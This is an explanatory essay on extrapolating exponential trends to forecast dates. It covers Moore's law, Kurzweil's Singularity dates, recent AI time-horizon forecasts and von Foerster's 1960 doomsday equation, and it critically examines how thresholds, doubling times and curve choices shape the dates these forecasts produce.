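# Extrapolating exponential trends in technology forecasting, and the risk of fitting the curve to a chosen date

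## How a trend becomes a date

Trend extrapolation is a forecasting method in which an analyst fits a curve to past measurements of a quantity and extends it beyond the last measurement. Technology forecasters often apply it to quantities that have grown exponentially, such as the number of components on a computer chip or the amount of calculation a fixed sum of money buys. To get a date from the curve, they need a threshold, a level of the quantity that they equate with the event they want to predict. The crossing date is when the extended curve reaches that level. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, relied heavily on such curves when he forecast a technological "singularity" for 2045, and several AI forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are built the same way.

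Besides the threshold, the analyst has to choose a fit window (the stretch of past data the curve has to match) and a functional form (the family of curves). The functional form matters most where the curve extends beyond the data.

### The curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every unit of time. It then doubles at regular intervals, and the length of that interval is the doubling time, T. If the quantity stands at x_now today, its level at a later time t is

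x(t) = x_now × 2^((t − t_now) / T)

Textbooks more often write the same curve as x_now × e^(r(t − t_now)), where r is the growth rate. Setting this equal to twice x_now and solving for the elapsed time gives T = ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.693 / r. Jones (2005), in notes for a short course at Stanford, calculates that a population growing at 2% a year doubles in 34.7 years. Conversely, a quantity that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year. Falling costs fit the same formula with a negative r, and the interval is then the time the cost takes to halve.

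On an ordinary axis an exponential soon runs off the top of the page, so analysts usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples and the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Every doubling therefore has the same height, and because doublings also come at equal intervals, the curve becomes a straight line. The University of Maryland's *What does exponential growth look like?* (2007), a teaching page, describes this as the graph "unbending" itself. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. Much of the method's appeal is that anyone can extend the line with a ruler.

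The S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential, slows and levels off at a ceiling M:

x(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t_m)))

Here a sets the steepness and t_m is the date of the inflection point, where growth per unit of time peaks. For a logistic curve, this happens at half the ceiling. Growth per unit of time is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) tabulates how slowly the S-curve diverges from the exponential it first resembles. When the S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, the exponential is only about 11% higher. When the S-curve has reached half its ceiling, the exponential is twice as high.

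A hyperbola bends the other way:

x(t) = C / (t0 − t)^k

Each doubling takes less time than the one before, exactly half as long when k = 1, and the curve becomes infinite at the date t0. Growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking is called superexponential. It curves upward on a logarithmic scale, while an S-curve flattens.

### The crossing date

For an exponential, the crossing date takes one line of algebra. Put the threshold in place of x(t), divide both sides by the present level and take logarithms to base 2:

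t* = t_now + T × log2(threshold / present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go, and T is how long each one takes.

If a quantity doubles every two years and a forecaster expects an event when it reaches a thousand times its present level, the event is about 20 years away, because a thousandfold rise takes just under ten doublings. If the forecaster has badly misjudged what the event requires and the right threshold is ten times higher, reaching it takes another 3.3 doublings, which adds less than 7 years. If the threshold was right but the doubling time is three years instead of two, the event comes about 10 years later.

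A tenfold error in the threshold or in the present level shifts the date by 3.3 doubling times however far away the threshold is, whereas the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the number of doublings left. For a threshold a million times above the present level, changing the doubling time from two years to three adds 20 years to the forecast. A tenfold error in the threshold adds less than 7 years at a two-year doubling time. A forecaster who is vague about the threshold can therefore still give a fairly firm date, provided the doubling time is well established.

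That reassurance holds only if the growth stays exponential. The table below adds the other two curves to the invented example. All three start from the same present level, and their next doubling takes two years (to within a day for the S-curve).

| Curve | Years to 1,000 times the present level | Years to 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 19.9 | 26.6 |
| S-curve with a ceiling at 2,000 times the present level | 21.9 | never |
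| Hyperbola with k = 1 | just under 4 | just under 4 (about a day later) |

On the hyperbola, the choice of threshold hardly affects the date, because the curve reaches nearly every level close to t0. On the S-curve, it can determine whether there is a date at all, because the curve never crosses a threshold above its ceiling. Yet two years after the start, this S-curve is only about 0.05% below the exponential, a gap that few measurements of technology could detect.

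### Moore's law

The best-known trend line of this sort dates from 1965, when the trade magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, what would happen to the industry over the next ten years. Moore (1965) based his answer, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, on cost. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past some point so many chips come out faulty that the saving disappears. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular circuit size at any given time, and Moore put that size at 50 components for 1965. It had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year". He called the longer term "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which gave him 65,000 components in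 1975.

Moore's graph has only five data points. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* lists the Fairchild products they probably represent: a single transistor from 1959, then circuits with 7, 18, 34 and 58 components from about 1962, 1963, 1964 and 1965. Moore plotted them on a base-two logarithmic scale, where each step up is one doubling, and extended the line by a decade. Sixteen yearly doublings from one transistor in 1959 give 65,536 in 1975, hence the 65,000. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), Moore admitted that the obscure scale made it a bit hard to see that he was going from sixty components to sixty thousand.

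The ten-year forecast was therefore based on six years of data, with four of the five points in the second half of that period. Even the six-year span is somewhat uncertain, because the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the history of the forecast, dates the points from 1959 to 1964, whereas Moore's retrospective places the last one in 1965. From the first point to the last, the doubling time is about 12 months using Moore's dates and about 10 using the museum's. Over ten years of extrapolation, that small difference changes the result by a factor of nearly four.

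Moore used his trend line to estimate the level at a chosen date, but the same line can be used to estimate when the trend will reach a chosen level. The following decade provided an out-of-sample test, a check against data not used in the fit, and the forecast did well. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports that complexity doubled nine times in the ten years instead of the predicted ten, so the forecast was about a year early. Magid (2015), in *Moore's law turns 50*, quotes Moore calling the forecast "a wild extrapolation" whose accuracy he had no right to expect. One good result from five data points is weak evidence that the method works in general, and Moore did not treat it as a reason to extend the line further.

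In his speech *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold rise in components per chip since 1959 into factors. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, together 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components. He expected larger chips and finer lines to keep contributing at their old pace. But the densest memory chip of 1975 had almost no wasted space left, so he expected at most another factor of four from cleverness.

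Factors that multiply on an ordinary scale add on a logarithmic one, so the 16 doublings since 1959 can be divided among their causes. Between six and seven came from cleverness, a share that Moore said in his retrospective he had rounded to half. Without that half, each remaining doubling would take twice as long, so he revised his forecast: by the end of the decade, the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two.

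Moore delayed the change because he knew Intel was developing several larger memory chips of the same dense type, and he thought they would sustain yearly doubling for another five years. But these chips were very sensitive to radiation, and stray particles from the packaging material erased stored bits. Intel released no more of them after the first, and the slope changed at once. A forecaster in 1975 estimating when chips would be a thousand times more complex would have got 1985 from the old yearly doubling, 1990 from Moore's revised forecast with its five-year delay, and 1995 from a two-year doubling that began immediately, all with the same starting level and threshold. Mollick (2006) finds it odd that companies came to hear Moore's law described as "the only stable ruler" in a changing industry when Moore had revised it after ten years.

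The same speech contains an extrapolation that failed outright. Moore observed that silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, had grown about as fast as the chips themselves, and said that they could be expected to go on growing. A colleague at Intel later extended that curve to the year 2000 and arrived at a wafer 57 inches across. The wafers that the industry was using when Moore wrote his retrospective measured 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches. In that retrospective he says he made some of his extrapolations just to show how ridiculous it is to extrapolate exponentials. "No exponential is forever," he told engineers at a chip-design conference, as eWeek reported. (How the chip trend itself later slowed is a separate story.)

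### Why an exponential has no knee

On an ordinary scale, an exponential tends to look like a long flat stretch, a bend and then a steep climb. Popular writing calls the bend the "knee" of the curve, and TechTalks' *Is it time to retire futurism?*, a critical essay, quotes Kurzweil's description of it as the point where "events erupt at an increasingly furious pace". An exponential has no such point that could serve as a natural forecast date, because it grows by the same percentage in every equal period and so every stretch has the same shape.

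The apparent bend in an exponential curve depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Halving every value on the curve gives exactly the same curve moved one doubling time to the right, so changing the vertical scale has the same effect as sliding the curve sideways. If a viewer sees the bend where the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height, and the doubling time is two years, the bend is always 6.6 years before the curve leaves the top of the chart. Raising the top of the chart from 1,000 to 1,000,000 therefore moves the bend 20 years later, with the same data. In *The Singularity Myth*, a hostile review of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, Modis (2006) plots a single exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent bend moves from time 70 to time 7.

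Most charts stop at the latest measurement and scale the axis to fit it, so the take-off often seems to be happening now. *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on the technology blog The Technium, observes that an exponential will always appear to shoot upward "just about now", whenever that is. It illustrates this by extending one curve ten years at a time. With each extension, the stretch that had looked vertical becomes part of the flat section, and a new vertical stretch appears at the right-hand edge.

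Modis leaves room for defining the knee instead as the level at which growth begins to have a serious effect on society. This is reasonable, but it makes the knee a threshold that someone has to choose and defend, because the shape of an exponential doesn't determine it. An S-curve does have a distinctive point, the inflection point, and a hyperbola has t0. A forecaster needs grounds for thinking that the growth follows one of these curves before using its distinctive point.

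### Four ways to extend the line

Forecasters who accept the same past data still disagree about how to extend the curve. Some extend the exponential and get a single date from the formula above. Others think the doubling time is shrinking and fit a hyperbola, so their date hardly depends on the threshold. Those who expect a ceiling fit an S-curve, which reaches the threshold later than the exponential does, if at all. Whether and when it does depends on how high they put the ceiling.

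The remaining approach keeps the exponential trend but forecasts a range of dates instead of one. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the trend as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the quantity moves by an average step plus a random shock, and the next year's step starts from the resulting value. Shocks therefore accumulate instead of cancelling around a fixed line, and the likely error grows with the forecast horizon even if the analyst knows the average step exactly. The forecast includes error bars, and some dates for crossing a given threshold are more probable than others.

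## The case for reading dates off exponential trends

Kurzweil began extrapolating trends to time his own projects. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he explains that most inventors fail because the market isn't ready when their product arrives, even if the product works. So he modelled how quickly computers, data storage, communications and other technologies were improving. He later extended the same curves by decades and arrived at his two best-known dates: 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can do, and 2045 for the Singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes both dates, and he kept both in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

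The dates depend on a theory of why computing should keep improving exponentially and on an estimate of how much computing a human brain does.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls the theory the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) presents it as a law of evolution in general, including biology and technology. Progress speeds up through positive feedback, because the methods that come out of one stage help create the next. Kurzweil gives an example from computing in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004 they were using workstations that worked out many of the details of the next generation, and automated factories did the assembly. He adds that innovations multiply each other's effects, as when a better circuit and a better processor layout each raise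 a computer's speed by their own factor.

People also spend more on developing computing as it becomes more cost-effective, and Kurzweil argues that this increases the growth rate itself.

Kurzweil sets this out in a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

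V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V

Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, so W and V both rise exponentially with a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil next adds spending on computation, N, which he assumes is also growing exponentially:

dW/dt = c2 × N × V

The growth rate of W is now c1 × c2 × N, which rises as fast as spending does. The result is a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate is itself growing exponentially. (The solution printed in the essay is slightly off. Its exponent rises with the square of time, whereas these equations make the exponent grow exponentially.)

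In this model, the feedback between tools and knowledge produces only ordinary exponential growth. The doubling time shrinks only because spending rises, and it would stop shrinking if spending levelled off. A double exponential grows faster than an exponential, but unlike a hyperbola it never becomes infinite. Kurzweil writes that growth rates will stay finite, and that the Singularity will look like a sudden break only from the limited perspective of present-day humans.

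### One trend through five technologies

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines and computers, from the devices that processed the 1890 American census to the personal computers of about 2000. For each one he plots price-performance, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys after adjusting for inflation. The machines use five types of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which are the only type Moore's law covers.

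On a logarithmic scale, the points curve upward instead of following a straight line. Kurzweil reports that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. (Critics dispute his choice of data, as they do the chart of historical milestones with which he takes the law back to the origin of life.)

The number of components on a chip doubled only every two years, but Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, explains the faster yearly doubling by multiplying separate improvements. The price of a transistor halved about every 1.6 years. Transistors also became about a thousand times faster over thirty years, doubling in speed every three years. Together, these improvements give one doubling about every 1.04 years, close to the 1.1 years he reports for the cost of one transistor switching once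 to halve. Improvements in processor design add to this rate.

He agrees with his critics that each individual technology follows an S-curve and levels off once engineers have exhausted its potential. But as a technology matures, research money moves to possible successors, and by the time the old technology stalls, one of them is usually in use somewhere. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller. By about 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios, and they later replaced tubes in computers. On this account, the long exponential is a chain of S-curves, each higher and faster than the one before.

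Kurzweil answers the objection that every exponential runs out of resources by arguing that technology can move to a new method. Rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran out of resources because they had only one habitat. Physics does set a ceiling, but Kurzweil puts it far above the highest level he uses to date the Singularity, which is 10^26 calculations per second. He calculates that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform 10^42 calculations per second (a 1 followed by 42 zeros) without giving off much heat.

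He also responds to the claim that Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which chip makers hit their targets because they all plan around the same road map. Magnetic disk storage improved exponentially too, though different engineers at different companies were working on a different technical problem, how to pack data onto a magnetic surface. That is decent evidence that exponential improvement isn't peculiar to one industry's planning.

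The argument about successors gives a reason to expect that a successor will exist, but a crossing date also depends on the successor arriving on time. If transistors had become usable ten years later, computing might have had a long plateau in the middle of the century, and every later date would have slipped. The chart contains only four such transitions, and Kurzweil identified them all in hindsight. He did predict the next one, writing in 2005 that flat chips would reach the end of their S-curve before 2020 and that three-dimensional molecular computing would take over.

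### From one brain to all of them

To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil needs a threshold, and he takes it from the human brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second for each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Ten billion such brains, his round figure for the human race, make 2 × 10^26. He then fitted a formula to the twentieth-century machines:

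calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11)

This gives 10^−5 calculations a second for 1900, or one every 28 hours, and about 2.5 billion a second for 2000. The curve reaches the capacity of one human brain in late 2023 and of all human brains in 2049. These dates match those in the essay.

The curvature matters much more for the distant threshold than for the near one. The formula gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and about eight months in 2049. If the doubling time had stayed at 1.2 years from 2000 onwards, the date for one brain would be about 4 years later and the date for the whole human race about 18 years later. Kurzweil also notes that his figures from 2000 onwards count a simplified kind of calculation, suited to imitating neural connections, which he takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than the conventional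 kind. He estimates that a factor of 100 is equivalent to about six years of growth.

For the 2005 book he estimated the brain differently, by asking how much computing it takes to reproduce what a part of the brain does and then scaling up:

- The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the image-processing part of the retina makes 10 million detections of edges and motion a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than this tissue, which gives roughly 10^14 instructions per second for the whole.
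- Lloyd Watts, who built software models of human hearing, needed 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10^14.
- Researchers at the University of Texas simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum with 10^8 calculations per second. At the same rate, 100 billion neurons need 10^15.

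Kurzweil rounded up to 10^16 to be cautious. The agreement between the three estimates is somewhat reassuring, but each assumes that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing per gram or per neuron as the part studied.

Personal computers performed a little over 10^9 calculations per second in 2005, and his curve projects that $1,000 will buy 10^16 per second in 2025. He then moves the date up to about 2020 for two reasons. Chips built for one repetitive kind of calculation can be a thousand times more cost-effective, which he counts as eight years of progress. Using idle computers on the internet might add another factor of 100 to 1,000.

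That gives him only the hardware. He writes that the software will take "about a decade longer", which puts human-level AI at about 2030, within a year of his forecast of 2029. The trend in computing therefore supplies roughly the first fifteen years of that forecast, and the last ten depend on a separate judgement about how soon neuroscientists will understand the brain well enough for engineers to copy its methods.

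The 2045 date involves more steps. Kurzweil starts from world spending on computation, which he put at $100 billion a year in 2005 and expected to reach $1 trillion by 2030. He calculates that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second, so a year's spending of $1 trillion will buy 10^26, the capacity of all human brains. He does not call that the Singularity, because it would not yet be a profound expansion of human intelligence. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second. A year's production will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, so he sets the date at 2045.

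The factor of a billion does not follow from the trend. If machines only had to match all human brains combined, the same reasoning would put the Singularity in the early 2030s.

Kurzweil also allows only about 15 years for the last stretch, from 10^17 to 10^26. That is 30 doublings, or one every six months. He thinks specialised chips and shared machines would probably raise the early-2030s figure to 10^20, but reaching 10^26 from there would still take a doubling about every nine months. At one doubling a year, 10^17 in the early 2030s would become 10^26 in the early 2060s. In his 2001 model, the doubling time shrank because expenditure rose, yet in this calculation spending is about $1 trillion a year both in 2030 and in the mid-2040s.

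| Work | Threshold, in calculations per second | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 essay | One brain, 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2023 (elsewhere in the essay, around 2020) |
| 2001 essay | One brain, 2 × 10^16 | one cent | about 2037 |
| 2001 essay | All human brains, 2 × 10^26 | $1,000 | about 2049 |
| 2001 essay | All human brains, 2 × 10^26 | one cent | about 2059 |
| 2005 book | One brain, 10^16 | $1,000 | 2025 from the curve, about 2020 with specialised chips and shared machines |
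| 2005 book | All human brains, 10^26 | $1,000 | mid-2040s |

Kurzweil halved his thresholds between the essay and the book, which should have made each date earlier by one doubling time, or at most a year. Instead, the curve's date for one human brain moved two years later, though he kept his round figure of 2020. In the essay he had called 2020 consistent with his earlier predictions, and his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had already argued that computers would come to rival human intelligence. The curve's date for all human brains moved several years earlier, much more than halving the threshold can explain.

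### What a wrong threshold costs

Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, but Kurzweil's best defence of his forecast is that even a large error in his estimate would change the date little. If the estimate is a thousand times too low, he writes, the Singularity comes about 8 years later. An error by a factor of a million delays it by about 15 years, and a factor of a billion by about 21. These factors correspond to roughly 10, 20 and 30 doublings, so at a steady one doubling a year the delays would be 10, 20 and 30 years. His delays are shorter because he expects the doubling time to keep shrinking.

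The defence is strong even without the shrinking, because few forecasting methods can tolerate as much uncertainty about the target. Kurzweil's upper bound is 10^19 calculations per second, for a brain simulation that reproduces the complex behaviour of individual neurons, which might be necessary to copy a particular person's mind. His lowest estimate is 10^14. If computing speed doubles every year, that 100,000-fold difference moves the forecast date by about 17 years.

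He adds that people who reject such forecasts are usually extrapolating in a straight line without noticing. Any exponential looks straight over a short enough period, so even well-informed people assume that the recent pace of change will continue. Kurzweil tells of a Nobel prizewinner on a panel who said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off. Kurzweil replied that this was a reasonable estimate of the work involved at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so the hundred years would take only 25. (A steady doubling every decade gives 30, though he holds that the acceleration is increasing too.)

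His better example is the Human Genome Project. When it began in 1990, critics pointed out that the work would take thousands of years at the speed of the time. The scientists finished slightly ahead of their fifteen-year schedule, and between 1990 and 2004 the cost of reading one base pair, the unit of the genetic code, fell from about ten dollars to a couple of cents. The critics were wrong because they assumed a constant speed when it was growing exponentially. The example doesn't show which other quantities will grow exponentially.

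The defence doesn't cover errors in the doubling time, which matter more the further off the threshold is. Kurzweil's thresholds are the points at which $1,000 buys as much computing as one human brain, and as much as all human brains. Counting from a personal computer of 2005, they were 23 and 56 doublings away. He compares the IBM computer he used as a student in 1967 with his notebook computer of 2004 and finds 24 doublings in 37 years, or one every 18.5 months. At that pace, the first threshold arrives in 2041 and the second in 2092. He argues that this comparison understates progress because it leaves out improvements in memory, storage and software. He may be right, but a few months' difference in the doubling time moves the date of the second threshold by decades.

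A bigger problem is that computing power may be the wrong thing to measure. Kurzweil himself calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. The date then depends on whichever comes last, the hardware or the knowledge of what to run on it. He expects that knowledge to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, and cites trends in the resolution of brain scanners and the pace of neuroscience. But he has no curve for how well we understand the brain, so he has no doubling time from which to calculate a date. If the software took forty years instead of ten, human-level AI would arrive in about 2060 even if the hardware forecast were correct to the year. A thousandfold error in computing power shifts the date by only ten doublings, but that doesn't limit the delay from software.

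### The same argument about AI

Forecasters who extend AI trends have partly closed this gap by measuring what AI systems do as they grow, so they no longer need to estimate how much computing a brain does.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took a step in this direction in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. He still counted inputs. The computing power used to train the leading models was growing about threefold a year, and the efficiency of algorithms was growing at roughly the same rate. He also counted improvements that let a model make better use of abilities it already had. But he based his threshold on what earlier growth had achieved. He judged that in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He argued that similar growth over the next four years should bring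 a similar jump, making human-level AI by 2027 plausible. He wrote that believing this required only believing in straight lines on a graph.

The lines he meant plotted inputs. To link them to a level of ability, he relied on his own impression of how the models compared with schoolchildren, as Kurzweil had relied on an estimate of the brain's computing power.

In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a measure of output that forecasters could extrapolate directly. The measure, called the time horizon, is how long a skilled human needs to do the tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years.

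Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used this trend in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* to forecast that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. He published the post on 27 September 2025 in response to claims that AI progress was stalling, as PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports. He compared the sceptics to politicians and journalists in early 2020 who kept underrating COVID-19 long after the exponential trend had made the scale of the pandemic obvious.

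The comparison with COVID-19 supports only part of his case. In an epidemic, extrapolating case numbers a few weeks ahead works much better than assuming they will stay the same. But an epidemic slows as fewer people are left to infect, so the same method fails badly over a long enough period.

The method worked over the nine months or so that Schrittwieser's forecast covered. METR estimated horizons of 3 hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, according to Understanding AI. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 3 hours to eight hours in about June 2026, so progress was faster than forecast. However, these horizons are measured at 50% reliability, and an employee who finished half of their day-long assignments would not normally count as able to work unsupervised.

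Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to 4 June 2026, makes a more guarded, conditional forecast. It says that if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2026 handle tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven, and cites three of its own models: Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 at about four minutes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later at an hour and a half, and Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that at 12 hours. On those figures the doubling time was under three months in the first year and four months in the second, so Anthropic is extrapolating at the slower of the two rates.

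The forecast is easy to check with the crossing-date formula. If a working week is 40 hours, a two-week task takes 80 hours, which is 2.7 doublings from 12 hours. Starting in February 2026, the crossing date is January 2027 at four months per doubling and September 2027 at the old rate of seven months. The year is the same even if the recent acceleration turns out not to be real, because so few doublings are left, whereas Kurzweil's dates depended on dozens.

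Anthropic concedes that its exponentials may turn out to be S-curves. It considers an early stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve and none has bent yet. An S-curve with a distant ceiling wouldn't have bent yet either, so this is weak evidence about the long run. But a distant ceiling hardly matters for a forecast less than three doublings long. A near-term ceiling or shortage could make the forecast wrong, and Anthropic names some possibilities, including the supply of chips and electricity.

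Kurzweil's feedback argument has also returned, now with measurements. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When asked in March 2026, staff in its research teams gave a median estimate that they were producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

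The tools are helping to build the next tools. Whether this shortens the doubling time depends on the steps that haven't sped up. Anthropic found that once Claude was producing more code, human review became a bottleneck. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall speed. Kurzweil's equations have no such limit, because in them knowledge accumulates in direct proportion to computing power and money. Anthropic's figures are also about its own product, and outsiders can't easily check them.

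The time horizon is a much better measure than calculations per second for forecasting what AI can do, but it becomes harder to measure and interpret as it grows. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which METR said was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member guesses that the horizon on such software tasks will exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone can still measure it. The same essay questions whether the concept holds up at that length. A team can divide up a project of several weeks, but can hardly share a one-hour job such as debugging a single failing test. A model that completes a "three-week task" may therefore be doing many short tasks in a row, or solving a problem that would take a person three weeks of sustained thought.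 The curve would give the same date for both, though they are very different abilities.

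## Curves that reach infinity on a given day

Kurzweil needed a threshold to get a date, but a hyperbola has a built-in date, t0, at which it becomes infinite. The best-known forecast of this kind is about human population. In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated that the population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Mora and Amiot were his students.

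### Twenty-four estimates and one equation

Biologists usually assume that a population grows at a lower percentage rate as it becomes more crowded, which produces an S-curve and fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they can communicate. Fruit flies compete with each other for food and space, whereas people form coalitions against the hazards of nature, and a bigger coalition may do this better. So they assumed that the growth rate rises with the number of people, N:

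dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is a hyperbola:

N(t) = K / (t0 − t)^k

Here K is a constant that depends on a and k. When k is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the population and equals 1 divided by the number of years left until t0. The population therefore grows at 1% a year 100 years before t0, and at 10% a year 10 years before.

To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarding any that they suspected of merely copying another. A least-squares fit gave these values:

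- t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. That is a close fit for a curve with three constants that spans two thousand years, though nobody counted the world's population for most of that time.

They were also confident about the date. They wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence available in his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years and pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. But that 4% is a share of the time since the birth of Christ, and over that period the curve rises from fewer than three billion people to infinity.

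"Our great-great-grandchildren will not starve to death," the paper concludes. "They will be squeezed to death." Its formula gives 179 billion people one year before t0 and about 62 trillion one day before, when each person would have a little over two square metres of land. Nearly all the crowding would happen on the last day.

### How a decade became a Friday

The stated error of five and a half years either way gives a range from May 2021 to May 2032, about 4,000 days, and the title names one of them. That day comes from the decimals in 2026.87, since 0.87 of a year ends on 13 or 14 November, depending on how one counts. The error is too large for those decimals to be meaningful.

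The 13th was also von Foerster's birthday. He would have turned 115 that day, according to *Koniec świata w piątek 13 listopada 2026 roku*, a news report by the Polish radio station RMF24. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. It isn't clear whether von Foerster noticed a coincidence or adjusted the fit to match his birthday. A date rounded to a hundredth of a year covers about four days, so the chance of hitting his birthday by luck was roughly 1 in 100. But a small change to the list of estimates could easily have moved t0 by a few months. RMF24 claims that he designed the model to confirm a scenario fixed in advance. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, a historian's account based on von Foerster's archived papers, doesn't mention any such plan. If he did adjust the fit, he probably changed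 the day and month, and the year very little.

He clearly didn't expect infinitely many people. The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on past growth continuing, and TIME (1960) reported that he was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble any accelerating population is heading for. The authors also ran their curve backwards for fun, which put the first human being, a "hypothetical 'Adam'", about 200 billion years ago. Astronomers at the time thought the universe was 24 billion years old.

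They were more serious in recommending a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, which they calculated would mean roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster. By Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show that forecasting with a model whose rules never change is hopeless, and to persuade people to act before shortages limited the population. Rocha admired von Foerster, who had helped him early in his career, but the original paper's closing pages support this reading.

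MacEachern found some evidence in the archive that the authors chose their wording for effect. They had first written that humanity would "choke" to death, then changed it to the funnier "squeezed". The deadpan style eventually misled von Foerster himself. When *Science* sent him a letter it planned to print, he wrote a withering rebuttal, learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke, and hurriedly revised his reply. Much of the public learned only the date. Two weeks after the paper came out, the Science News headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) left out both the condition and the margin of error.

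### More people, more ideas

The hyperbola has a good economic justification that doesn't depend on von Foerster's coalitions. *Population Growth and Technological Change*, a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, contains the best-known version. A larger population has more potential inventors, and many people can use the same idea at once, so its technology should improve faster. Better technology then feeds more people.

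In a simplified form, let A be the level of technology. Each person has some chance of improving on what is already known, so technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to the population. Kremer also follows Malthus in assuming that the population rises to whatever number the technology can support:

dA/dt = g × N × A

N = b × A

Because N is always proportional to A, it grows at the same percentage rate, g × N. That gives dN/dt = g × N², the equation for a hyperbola with k = 1, very close to the fitted 0.990. In Kurzweil's basic model, new knowledge is proportional to computing power alone, which produces an ordinary exponential. In this model, it is proportional to the number of people multiplied by existing knowledge, and the extra multiplication is enough to produce an infinity. Yakovenko gets almost the same equation from a model in which knowledge sets the population's growth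 rate instead of its size. His version adds an exponential term that matters only while the population is small.

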